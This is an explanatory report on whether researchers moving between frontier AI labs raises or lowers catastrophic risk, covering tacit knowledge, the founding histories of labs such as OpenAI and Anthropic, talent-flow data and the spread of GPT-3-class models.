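# Does the spread of frontier AI researchers across labs raise or lower catastrophic risk?

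## What would make the spread of researchers dangerous or protective?

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their experienced staff sometimes leave to join a competitor or start a company, and they take what they know with them. Some of that knowledge helps the new company build stronger models, and some helps it test models and keep them from doing harm. A departure could therefore raise or lower the risk of an AI catastrophe.

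Frontier labs are organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. The boundary is vague, but California set one in SB 53, its 2025 law on large AI developers. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also has yearly revenue above $500 million. The think tank Brookings estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In ordinary use, "frontier lab" is a little broader and includes a young lab with hardly any revenue, or a developer outside the United States, if its models come close to the best.

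Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or an irreversible seizure of power. SB 53 uses the term for a much smaller harm, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. In a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes loss of control as a hypothesised situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. Considering the three outcomes separately helps because a change that makes an accident more likely can make a seizure of power harder.

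*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides AI research into implementation and research taste. Implementation means writing code, debugging it and running experiments. Research taste means deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from the results. Senior people tend to matter most for their taste. Experiments use expensive computing time, and good judgement saves it. On the paper's measure, a researcher with twice the experimental taste of another reaches the same result in half the time on the same hardware. This is one reason a company with a large stock of chips may still care a great deal about a single hire.

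### Tacit and codified knowledge

How much a researcher can carry to a new lab depends on the kind of knowledge. Codified knowledge is written down in papers, code or documents, so anyone who obtains these can copy it without the author's help. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. A good cyclist, for example, can explain the pedals and brakes, but a learner still has to ride to learn to balance. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, observed that "we can know more than we can tell", a line Dennis quotes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

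The early cyclotron is a laboratory example of the same thing. A cyclotron speeds up charged particles. A magnet bends their path into a circle, and an electric field pushes them twice on every turn. Ernest Lawrence and his student Stanley Livingston built the first successful one at Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *A New Lab for a New Science* describes how they found much of the design by accident. They had put a grid across the mouth of the electrode to keep the particles on course, but the beam got stronger when Livingston took the grid out. Thin pieces of iron beside the magnet, which made its field slightly uneven, also strengthened the beam.

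The Berkeley group published many papers about its cyclotrons, but as Dennis recounts, other builders often could not get a machine to work without one of Lawrence's students. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron in Washington worked. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *The Headmaster and His School*, Frédéric Joliot tried to manage alone in Paris, got the magnet design wrong and needed Berkeley's help. Japanese physicists copied every detail they had seen at Berkeley, including the makeshift repairs, which was sensible if nobody could tell them which details mattered. By 1939 almost every cyclotron laboratory had a direct tie to Lawrence's.

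That last fact is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a visit to Berkeley was just the easiest way to learn, nearly everyone would have gone even if they could have managed without it. Joliot's failure is more informative because it comes closer to showing what happened without the visit. A later case gives clearer evidence still. In 1970 the sociologist Harry Collins began following groups trying to copy a new type of gas laser. In an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that nobody succeeded without spending time in a laboratory that had a working one. The journals gave good instructions, but builders who worked from a circuit diagram put a heavy component on the bench, which left one wire too long for the laser to fire. Anyone who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the component close.

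Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, sorts the knowledge that passes between people in such visits into five kinds. The first is merely concealed, such as tricks that the expert could write down but prefers to keep, or that a journal has no room for. The others are details that neither side thinks to mention, things that one can show but not describe, habits whose importance the expert has never noticed, and skills that people exercise without knowing how, like speaking their native language. Collins studied a measurement on sapphire crystals that a Moscow group had made and that Western laboratories failed to match for about twenty years. A Glasgow team matched it in 1999, after a Moscow physicist had twice come to work with them for a week. They had mostly learned patience from him. They used to accept a figure after a morning of consistent readings, but he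 would keep adjusting the apparatus for days before believing one.

Both concealed knowledge and truly tacit knowledge matter for AI labs, and they need different protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that a lab's technical insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through an ordinary conversation. A contract can forbid a departing employee to reveal a particular secret, but it cannot make the employee forget how to judge an experiment. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes this point about confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law, and *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) adds that workers often learn such AI skills only by working for a capable employer.

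Tacit knowledge also loses value over time, so a researcher's head start is worth most while a method is new. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", and now laboratories buy a machine. AI may speed this up. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents language models as a way to infer an expert's unspoken rules from the expert's decisions and put them into words for novices.

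### Circulation and new labs

A researcher who leaves a lab can join a competitor or found a new lab, and discussions of "talent flows" tend to treat these as the same thing. Suppose lab A is a year ahead of lab B, with lab C behind both. If a senior researcher moves from A to B, that may shrink A's lead, the distance between the most advanced developer and the next one, but there are still three labs. If the researcher founds lab D instead, B gains nothing directly, but there may eventually be four labs at the frontier. D is then a spin-off lab, one whose founders left an existing lab. It will probably hire from A, B and C, so founding a lab usually leads some researchers to move between labs too.

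Researchers spread when experienced staff end up in more labs, either by founding a new one or by joining an existing one. Neither has a guaranteed result. A spin-off can run out of money before it trains a notable model, and one good hire can turn a straggler into a contender. People also move to the leading lab, which widens its lead. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, traced job changes in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022 and found that AI workers increasingly moved to the same firms. The top tenth of hiring firms took 55.8% of the inflow in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Yet the firms at the centre of the network kept changing. In the United States, about 27% of them lost their central place from one year to the next, compared with fewer than 10% in the network for other jobs.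 The data cover AI jobs of every sort, at Walmart and JPMorgan Chase as well as at Alphabet, so they don't settle anything about frontier labs, but they make it unsafe to assume that firms become more equal when people move between them.

### How a move could change the risk

There are seven main paths from a move to a change in catastrophic risk, and they do not all point the same way.

Movement of researchers between labs could raise the risk by speeding up progress across the whole field. No lab finds every useful idea first, so even the leader gains from hiring people who know what its rivals have tried. Faster progress raises the risk more if safety research mainly needs time than if it mainly needs stronger models to study. If movement does speed up progress, the frontier should advance faster after many moves than after few, but this effect will be hard to isolate because labs also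 keep adding computing power.

Each additional contender adds another chance for something to go wrong. If each of *n* labs had an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 1%, that is 4.9% for five labs and 5.9% for six. Real labs' risks are not independent, however. Labs train models in similar ways and might well fail in similar ways, in which case a sixth lab would add less risk than the formula implies. An extra contender may also be protective, by making it harder for any one developer to seize power. Showing that the spread of researchers affects risk by adding contenders would require finding spin-offs that reached the frontier when no other new lab would have taken their place, and then examining how carefully they behaved.

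A smaller lead leaves a lab less time for caution. A lab that is a year ahead can spend three months on extra tests and still be first, but a lab that is one month ahead can't. It may start racing, which means giving up caution for speed because a rival might get there first. Race models and experiments can help estimate how strongly rivals affect caution. Like an extra contender, a narrow lead also has a benefit, because it leaves the leader less able to dominate everyone else. To show that a hire reduced caution in this way, a study would need to find that the gap between labs shrank after the hire and that a lab then cut a precaution. A smaller gap alone would show only capability diffusion, the process by which other developers become able to build what a leading lab can build.

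A researcher's move may be protective if they bring safety knowledge, meaning the technical skill of making, testing and monitoring AI systems so that they do not cause harm. If that skill is partly tacit, hiring may be the only quick way to get it. This lowers the risk, with two reservations. First, some safety techniques also make a product better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, is the obvious candidate. Second, a lab with better safeguards may take more risks because each one now looks smaller (risk compensation). Good evidence of a protective effect would be that the lab adopted a test or safeguard soon after the hire that it had been unable to run before, and that its models did better when outsiders examined them.

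When a safety researcher changes labs, the old lab loses what the new one gains. It may lose more if a whole team leaves, or if the person who left was the one willing to object in meetings. This loss raises the risk, and signs of it would include unfilled safety posts, shorter testing and abandoned commitments. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on where an extra specialist does the most good. The tenth safety researcher at one lab may add less than the first at another, which favours spreading them out. But some safety work may need a large team in one place, and a specialist is worth more at the lab with the most dangerous models.

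The spread of researchers can strengthen or weaken safety norms, the shared expectations in a lab about which precautions it must take even when they set it back. Newcomers may bring strict norms with them or adopt looser ones, and if the most cautious people are the ones who leave, their old colleagues may become less careful. Published policies are poor evidence of these effects. Many developers have a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, but SB 53 now requires large ones to write, publish and follow a similar policy, whoever works there. Much stronger evidence would be a lab delaying a release at real expense because staff who had learned to expect such delays elsewhere urged it to.

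The last path, bargaining power, does not require anyone to move. Researchers who could easily find another job can press their employer for more testing, but also for more pay, more computing power or a faster release, so whether their influence raises or lowers risk depends on what they want. Counts of job changes won't measure this influence. Better evidence would be decisions that managers reversed after staff threatened to leave, together with what the staff had asked for.

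### What would have happened anyway

Judging any of these paths requires comparing it with what would have happened if the researcher had stayed or nobody had founded the lab. If a rival would have matched a method in eight months on its own, but matches it in five after hiring someone who knows it, the hire saved the rival three months.

Rivals can learn in many ways besides hiring each other's researchers. They read papers, steal, and reach the same ideas independently, sometimes helped by simply knowing that an idea works. A physicist in Collins's study said of one notoriously fiddly laser, "Once you know it will go you can do it." In US Senate testimony on how Chinese companies keep up with American ones, Toner (2026) lists distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), cyber intrusion and insiders, but warns against attributing Chinese advances to theft alone, since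 Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative in their own right. A job move adds little when rivals can easily get the same knowledge in these ways, but it may add a lot when the missing knowledge is tacit. Even then, Dennis judges that in the case of nuclear weapons, a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme down without stopping it.

Researchers can be replaced too. A company that fails to recruit one expert will try the next, and investors who want to fund a new lab may find other founders, possibly less careful ones. A researcher who stays at a lab may not make anyone safer if its managers have stopped listening to them.

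The test has to apply to safety as strictly as to capability. The rival might have learned a published safety method without the hire, just as it might have learned a published training method. Counting all the safety knowledge researchers bring, but only the capability knowledge the rival would otherwise have lacked, could make their spread look more protective than it is, and doing the reverse could make it look more dangerous.

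The answer may also change as AI takes over parts of the research. Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight research problems to AI models and 24 human experts. A separate AI agent did all the coding, so only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently to reach results comparable to the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A lab that can pay for access to a model with this kind of judgement has less need to hire researchers away from a competitor. However, the problems gave quick, checkable feedback, and the test did not cover deciding which problems a lab should work on, which is also part of research taste.

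## Which labs came from which, and how often do researchers move?

Most of the frontier labs that started after 2014 had founders or early leaders from Google or OpenAI. Many of those founders have publicly explained why they left, but founders who are trying to attract staff and investors have an incentive to say they left over principle rather than money. Private emails from the time are better evidence than interviews given years later, but only a few have become public.

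### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when there were no frontier labs for them to leave. Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, recalls a tiny company in "a very unfashionable area" whose mission was to understand and recreate intelligence. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which put it under the same owner as Google's own AI research group, Google Brain, and some people in Silicon Valley began to worry that one company would control the technology.

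OpenAI grew out of that worry. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about it. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that it would be really bad news if it won. At a trial ten years later, Musk testified that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

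Musk gave that testimony while suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable mission, so it suited him to make the founding sound noble. Altman's email is harder to dismiss because he sent it before there was an organisation to defend. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) describes the same motive, a fear that a single tech giant would monopolise powerful AI. Concern about who would control AI seems to have driven the founding more than any disagreement about research. The plan also included safety measures. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has since published, Altman proposed that the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' contracts would mention this rule.

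OpenAI is only partly a spin-off of Google. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, had worked there, but Altman and Musk had not. The founders were soon fighting over control. By 2017 they had realised that a non-profit could not raise enough money, and Musk wanted to be chief executive and majority owner of a for-profit company. OpenAI executives worried that he "could become a dictator", according to Axios, and he left in 2018.

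Altman argued for a new lab on the grounds that somebody would build advanced AI anyway, so a second contender would only change who got there first. He did not mention, at least in that email, that a second contender might make the first one hurry.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a team leaving one frontier lab to found another. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and had earlier worked at Google Brain. He left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff. He explained why in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In 2019 and 2020, he said, his group became convinced that models would keep improving if developers simply trained them with more data and computing power, and OpenAI's leaders generally agreed. The group also concluded that such systems would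 be hard to control and would matter for national security, but it did not think the leaders were taking this seriously.

In other interviews, Amodei has emphasized different reasons for leaving OpenAI. According to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he wanted to build a more trusted model. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, transcribed in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that the two sides had disagreed about safety but that this "alone is not sufficient to leave", and that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he left because he could not trust OpenAI's leaders to be honest or to hold the values they professed. The Decoder, citing another interview, reports that Amodei led the GPT-3 project but that people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and how to release models.

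The accounts are compatible if Amodei distrusted the leaders' commitment to safety. But the difference still matters for preventing such splits, because testing for longer can keep a researcher who wants longer testing, but not one who no longer believes the lab's promises. Every account also comes from Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's closest competitor, so they are decent evidence of his motives but poor evidence of what OpenAI's leaders were like.

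Amodei has called the years since the split "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. It isn't a clean experiment, because each lab reacts to the other and nobody can observe how OpenAI would have developed if the group had stayed.

### The later spin-offs

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google for nearly the opposite reason. Shazeer had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and De Freitas had led the work on Google's early chatbots. Google was slow to turn them into products. Shazeer told the venture capital firm a16z that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", so they decided to do a start-up and "maximally accelerate". They founded Character.AI in late 2021. About a year earlier, what looked like too little caution had driven a group out of OpenAI, and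 now what looked like too much was driving people out of Google. (The danger Shazeer had in mind was embarrassment to Google, though, not catastrophe.)

Suleyman moved from DeepMind to another job at Google in 2019, and later founded Inflection AI with his former DeepMind colleague Karén Simonyan and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Inflection set out to make a personal assistant, more for commercial reasons than in protest. Arthur Mensch, who came from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta, founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023. They wanted a European lab that would release models for others to download and adapt.

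Musk started xAI in the same year, with researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. Its stated purpose was to understand the universe, but a wish to be in charge would explain its founding at least as well. Musk had already sought majority control of OpenAI and then, according to Axios, suggested merging it into Tesla.

Sutskever joined the failed attempt to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. The following June, Fortune (2024) reported, he launched Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. The company says its only goal and product is a safe AI far beyond human ability, and it promises to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. So although Sutskever had broken with OpenAI's leadership and the new lab made safety part of its goal, it still joined the race to build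 more capable AI.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with several former colleagues. They promised to share more of their research and to build models that people could adapt to their own needs, so on the surface they split from OpenAI over research direction.

Most of the new labs of 2026 were founded by people who left Google. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company wants to reach superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used to master games, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up scientific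 research with AI, according to *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup* (Kumar, 2026). By December Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

| Lab | Year | Founders and where they had worked | What mainly drove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman (no frontier lab yet existed) | Research direction |
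| OpenAI | 2015 | Altman, Musk and others, with Sutskever from Google | Control: fear of a Google monopoly |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and colleagues, from OpenAI | Safety, and distrust of OpenAI's leaders |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Shazeer and De Freitas, from Google | Product direction: freedom to release |
| Inflection AI | 2022 | Suleyman and Simonyan, from DeepMind, with Hoffman | Product direction |
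| Mistral AI | 2023 | Mensch, from DeepMind; Lample and Lacroix, from Meta | Research direction: open models |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk, formerly of OpenAI, with staff from several labs | Control |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Sutskever and Levy, from OpenAI, with Gross | Safety and research direction |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Murati and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI | Research direction |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | Silver, from DeepMind | Research direction |
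| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le, from Google | Research direction |

The last column involves some judgement, and motives overlap. None of these founders gave money as the main reason, but it must have made leaving easier. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in its first round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion.

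Money also explains why several spin-offs did not last as independent contenders. Most of Inflection's senior staff, including Suleyman, moved to Microsoft in March 2024, as *LLM History Series* records. Google rehired Shazeer and De Freitas the same year in a deal that also licensed Character.AI's technology. Character.AI then stopped developing its own models and turned to free ones such as Meta's, a change that *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* attributes to the enormous cost of building the most advanced models. In June 2026 the chip maker Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, whose founder Ashish Vaswani was another inventor of the transformer. In each case, an experienced team moved from a spin-off to a company that was already large. Counting new labs at launch therefore overestimates how many extra contenders there are a few years later.

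### Why employees leave to found rivals

In a famous Silicon Valley precedent, eight employees of William Shockley, a Nobel-winning physicist, quit in 1957 because they could not stand his management, and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. In 1968 two of them, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, left Fairchild to found Intel.

The economists Klepper and Thompson (2010) argue in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* that such quarrels are typical. In their model, people inside a firm get different and imperfect information about which strategy will be profitable. An employee who becomes sure enough that the firm is making a mistake, and can't persuade its leaders, leaves to try the alternative. This can happen without greed or mistreatment. Klepper's earlier work on the American car industry fits the pattern. Detroit's leading firms produced the most spin-offs, and those spin-offs tended to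 do better than other newcomers.

Spin-offs also form when a company leaves its knowledge unused. In *Knowledge Transfer through Inheritance*, Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004) found that American disk-drive makers strong in both technology and bringing new products to market produced fewer spin-offs than those strong in only one. A company that invents things it doesn't sell gives its staff a reason to go and sell them elsewhere. Google looks like a clear example in 2021, when it had a working chatbot and no plan to release it.

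*Entrepreneurial Spawning* (Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2005) compared two explanations for why employees leave large American companies to found start-ups. One is that a bureaucracy won't fund their ideas. The other is that working at an entrepreneurial firm teaches them how to start a company and introduces them to people who will back it. The data fit the second explanation better: firms that had once been venture-backed start-ups produced the most founders. OpenAI and DeepMind both resemble such firms, so they would probably produce spin-offs even without internal disagreements.

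The disagreement theory complicates the effect on catastrophic risk, because it implies that the people who leave a lab are the ones who disagree most with how it is run. On a question such as how fast to release a model, they may be the impatient staff or the cautious ones. If the impatient staff leave, the lab may become more careful, until it pays them to return, as Google did.

### The moves of 2025 and 2026

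Far more researchers join an existing competitor than start a lab. In the summer of 2025 Meta, which had fallen behind, set up Superintelligence Labs and tried to hire staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers in person, according to OODA Loop, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match them because he thought it unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. Pay had already been climbing for years. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites an estimate of $345,000 per employee at DeepMind in 2014, and a report of packages above $700,000 for top engineers around 2023.

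The offers attracted researchers, but Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* notes that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI. Meta also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, so that lab lost one of its three founders within about a year, even though it had promised to avoid distraction.

Thinking Machines, which had raised about $2 billion in July 2025, fared worse. By January 2026 its co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz were returning to OpenAI, along with Sam Schoenholz. Fortune (2026) reported that at least two more researchers were leaving that week, one of them for OpenAI. In the summer Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, also reportedly for OpenAI, to work on using AI to improve AI. By then Zoph was leaving OpenAI for the second time. People who go from OpenAI to a start-up and back make two moves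 each but end up where they began, perhaps with some new ideas. Researchers can therefore move often with little lasting spread across labs.

In June 2026, Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* treats the first two moves as defections from one lab to another, unlike the Essential AI deal, which was the sort of consolidation expected among start-ups. Google's shares fell by more than 5% on the next trading day, which *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) attributes to the news. Shazeer had gone from Google to a start-up, back to Google and then to OpenAI in under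 five years.

Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures: cash from Meta and Microsoft, the prospect of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public, low morale, and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. Others told Axios that access to computing power and influence over what gets built also mattered to them. Some researchers also expect AI to take over part of their work and want to use their bargaining power while they have it. A source told Axios that Amodei has expressed concern that new people are joining Anthropic for the pay and not the mission.

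DeepMind's attempt to keep its written research from competitors may have backfired by pushing researchers to leave and take their tacit knowledge to rivals. In 2025 it began delaying some strategically sensitive papers by six months so that competitors could not use them. Nolan quotes the founder of Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, as saying that departures picked up at around the same time. Researchers who had joined to publish open-ended science were now improving a Google product. The timing alone can't establish that the publication rules caused the departures, because the same months brought the highest pay offers the field had ever seen.

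### How much movement, and towards whom?

No reliable census of moves between frontier labs exists. Keenable, a service that compiles tables automatically from web pages, has two lists with very different totals. *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) lists 21 moves from January 2025 to late August 2026, while *frontier lab talent flows* lists 50 over much the same period. Neither is a good measurement, because such lists depend on which labs the compiler includes and overrepresent famous people, whose departures are more likely to make the news.

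Zeki's own data come closer to a census. The firm used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind was still hiring more people than it lost, but its ratio of arrivals to departures had fallen from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1. For 2025, Zeki puts the ratio at 3 to 1 for Meta, 5.7 to 1 for OpenAI and 22 to 1 for Anthropic.

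Those ratios depend on how fast a lab is growing as well as on the share of its researchers who leave, so they don't measure loyalty. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 20 leave in a year. If the lab doubles in size, it must hire 120, and the ratio of hires to departures is 6 to 1. If it stays the same size, it hires 20 and the ratio is 1 to 1, although the same share of people left. OpenAI closely resembles the growing lab, because its research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year since 2022. Very roughly, then, a fifth of them may leave each year. DeepMind's falling ratio reflects both slower hiring and more exits, but Nolan's article does not give the proportions.

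Retention figures avoid this problem. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it had hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). If these ratios compare head counts, they partly reflect that OpenAI and DeepMind were bigger and had more people to lose. Even so, a third of the people OpenAI had hired over those two years had left, taking a lot of know-how with them.

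The best evidence on the labour market as a whole is the October 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which drew on about 535 million employment records. It found that AI hiring has grown more concentrated, with the top tenth of firms making 73% of AI hires by 2022. AI hiring was unusually dispersed at first and has been moving closer to the pattern for other jobs, where the top tenth made about 83% of hires throughout.

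Past hiring attracts more hiring unusually strongly in AI. Li and colleagues estimated an exponent *α* such that a firm with *k* past hires attracts new ones at a rate proportional to *k*^*α*. If *α* is 1, a firm with a hundred times as many past hires gets a hundred times as many new ones. In the United States, *α* was 1.046 for AI jobs and 0.965 for others, so such a firm would get about 124 times as many new hires in AI and 85 times as many in other work. The advantage was larger still in Southeast Asia.

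Big employers pull ahead, but they don't stay on top for long. In Europe, 67% of the firms at the centre of the AI network were still there a year later, compared with 91% for other jobs. In Southeast Asia, the figures were 32% and 80%. American firms outside the centre were about three times as likely to move into it in AI as in other work. Researchers move often, but to a small number of employers, and those employers change. Firms that became much more central in the network were later worth about 10% more than similar firms that had not, although the study found no clear gain in earnings. The higher valuations may simply reflect good prospects, which attract both workers and investors.

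The study covers only companies listed on a stock exchange, so it leaves out several frontier labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and counts DeepMind as part of Alphabet. "Few places" here means a tenth of the 2,255 firms in the American AI network in 2022, or more than two hundred. The data stop in 2022 because records of job changes become patchy after that, so they miss every hiring wave since ChatGPT. None of these sources covers China in much depth, though DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built competitive models there without, according to Fortune, recruiting from the same pool of people.

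Zeki's newer figures suggest that the pattern has carried over. Kahn reports that by mid-2026 DeepMind's models had lost their top places on the leaderboards and it was releasing models more slowly than Anthropic and OpenAI. In Zeki's figures, those two labs took 39% of the people who left DeepMind, while Meta, the best-known lab trying to catch up with it, took 21%. At least in that year, more of DeepMind's leavers went to labs ahead of it than to Meta, which complicates the usual picture of a leader's secrets leaking to the labs behind it.

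## How much capability does a researcher carry to a new lab?

A researcher's move affects catastrophic risk mainly through what it enables the new lab to do. Hiring from a competitor may save the lab a year of work, or the lab may pay a large sum for knowledge its own staff would have worked out within a month.

### What papers leave out

Papers mostly report what worked. Suppose a lab tries twenty changes to its training method and two help. If it publishes anything, it describes those two. A rival can copy them from the paper, but it will probably waste computing time on some of the other eighteen unless it has hired someone who watched them fail. That person can pass on the list in an afternoon, so in Collins's terms the knowledge is concealed rather than truly tacit. It also becomes outdated, since an idea that fails on a small model sometimes works on a large one.

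The skill of running a very large training job is harder to pass on. Such a job uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and along the way chips fail or the model's error suddenly jumps. The cause of a jump could be a bug, a bad batch of data or a setting that worked fine at a smaller scale, and every wrong guess costs money. Someone who has seen the same symptom before will probably guess better, even if they can't say exactly why.

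The most senior people also bring research taste, including a sense of which experiment to run next. According to Axios, they can also persuade other sought-after scientists to join them. A lab that hires one famous researcher may therefore gain the knowledge of several, and counting only the famous names would miss most of that knowledge.

### Learning by hiring in ordinary companies

Economists call it learning by hiring when a firm gains knowledge from employees who used to work elsewhere. The largest test of this in AI so far is *AI Spillover is Different*, which uses about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. It identifies 1.2 million AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for keywords, and traces their moves into 3,502 publicly listed companies.

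For each company they calculated an "AI pool", which measures how AI-heavy its sources of staff were:

AI pool = Σ *aᵢ* × *pᵢ*

Here *aᵢ* is the share of source company *i*'s workforce that does AI work, and *pᵢ* is the share of the hiring company's AI recruits who came from *i*. If half the recruits came from a company where 4% of staff work on AI and half from one where 1% do, the pool is 2.5%. The researchers then tested whether companies with a higher pool percentage sold more, given the same materials, capital and labour.

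Doubling the AI pool goes with only about 0.35% more sales (the estimated coefficient is about 0.005). Earlier studies of ordinary information technology found effects of 2% to 3% on the same measure. The claim that AI spillovers are two to three times larger than IT spillovers comes from adjusting for the number of workers, since AI staff were about 0.2% of the workforce and IT staff about 2%. After that adjustment, each AI recruit seems to bring a lot.

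A good company may both sell more and attract better recruits, which would produce the same pattern even if they taught it nothing. The researchers tried to rule this out in two ways. One used differences in how strictly the recruits' home states enforced non-compete agreements, which affect who can move but shouldn't otherwise affect the hiring company's sales. The other used the hiring patterns of the recruits' previous employers. Both approaches gave a positive effect. The estimates were larger than before, and the researchers drew conclusions only from their direction.

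The study also reports that the gains came mainly from hiring out of "flat" organisations, with few layers of management. That result is less convincing, because flatness is measured as the number of employees divided by the number of levels. Since there are only twelve possible levels, the measure may largely reflect company size. A company with 60,000 staff and all twelve levels scores 5,000, while a start-up with 60 staff and three levels scores 20.

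The study supports the idea that people take AI know-how with them when they move between frontier labs, but it's little help in estimating how much. Most of the companies studied use AI to sell something else, and a 0.35% rise in sales can't be converted into months of progress on a frontier model.

### How GPT-3 spread

The spread of GPT-3 gives better evidence. OpenAI published this language model, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier investigated how other developers caught up. His case studies cover nine models, including GPT-3 itself, and run to late 2022.

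DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta was the first to replicate GPT-3 itself, with OPT-175B in May 2022, which Cottier puts at 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier counted a replication as successful if a developer trained a model of identical design from scratch and its results came within 2% of the original's. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried without success.

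The gap between the two figures doesn't mean that copying is harder than improving, because DeepMind was one of the best-equipped labs in the world and was building its own model, not a replica. It also held back the Gopher paper by an estimated nine months, so outsiders learned of its progress late.

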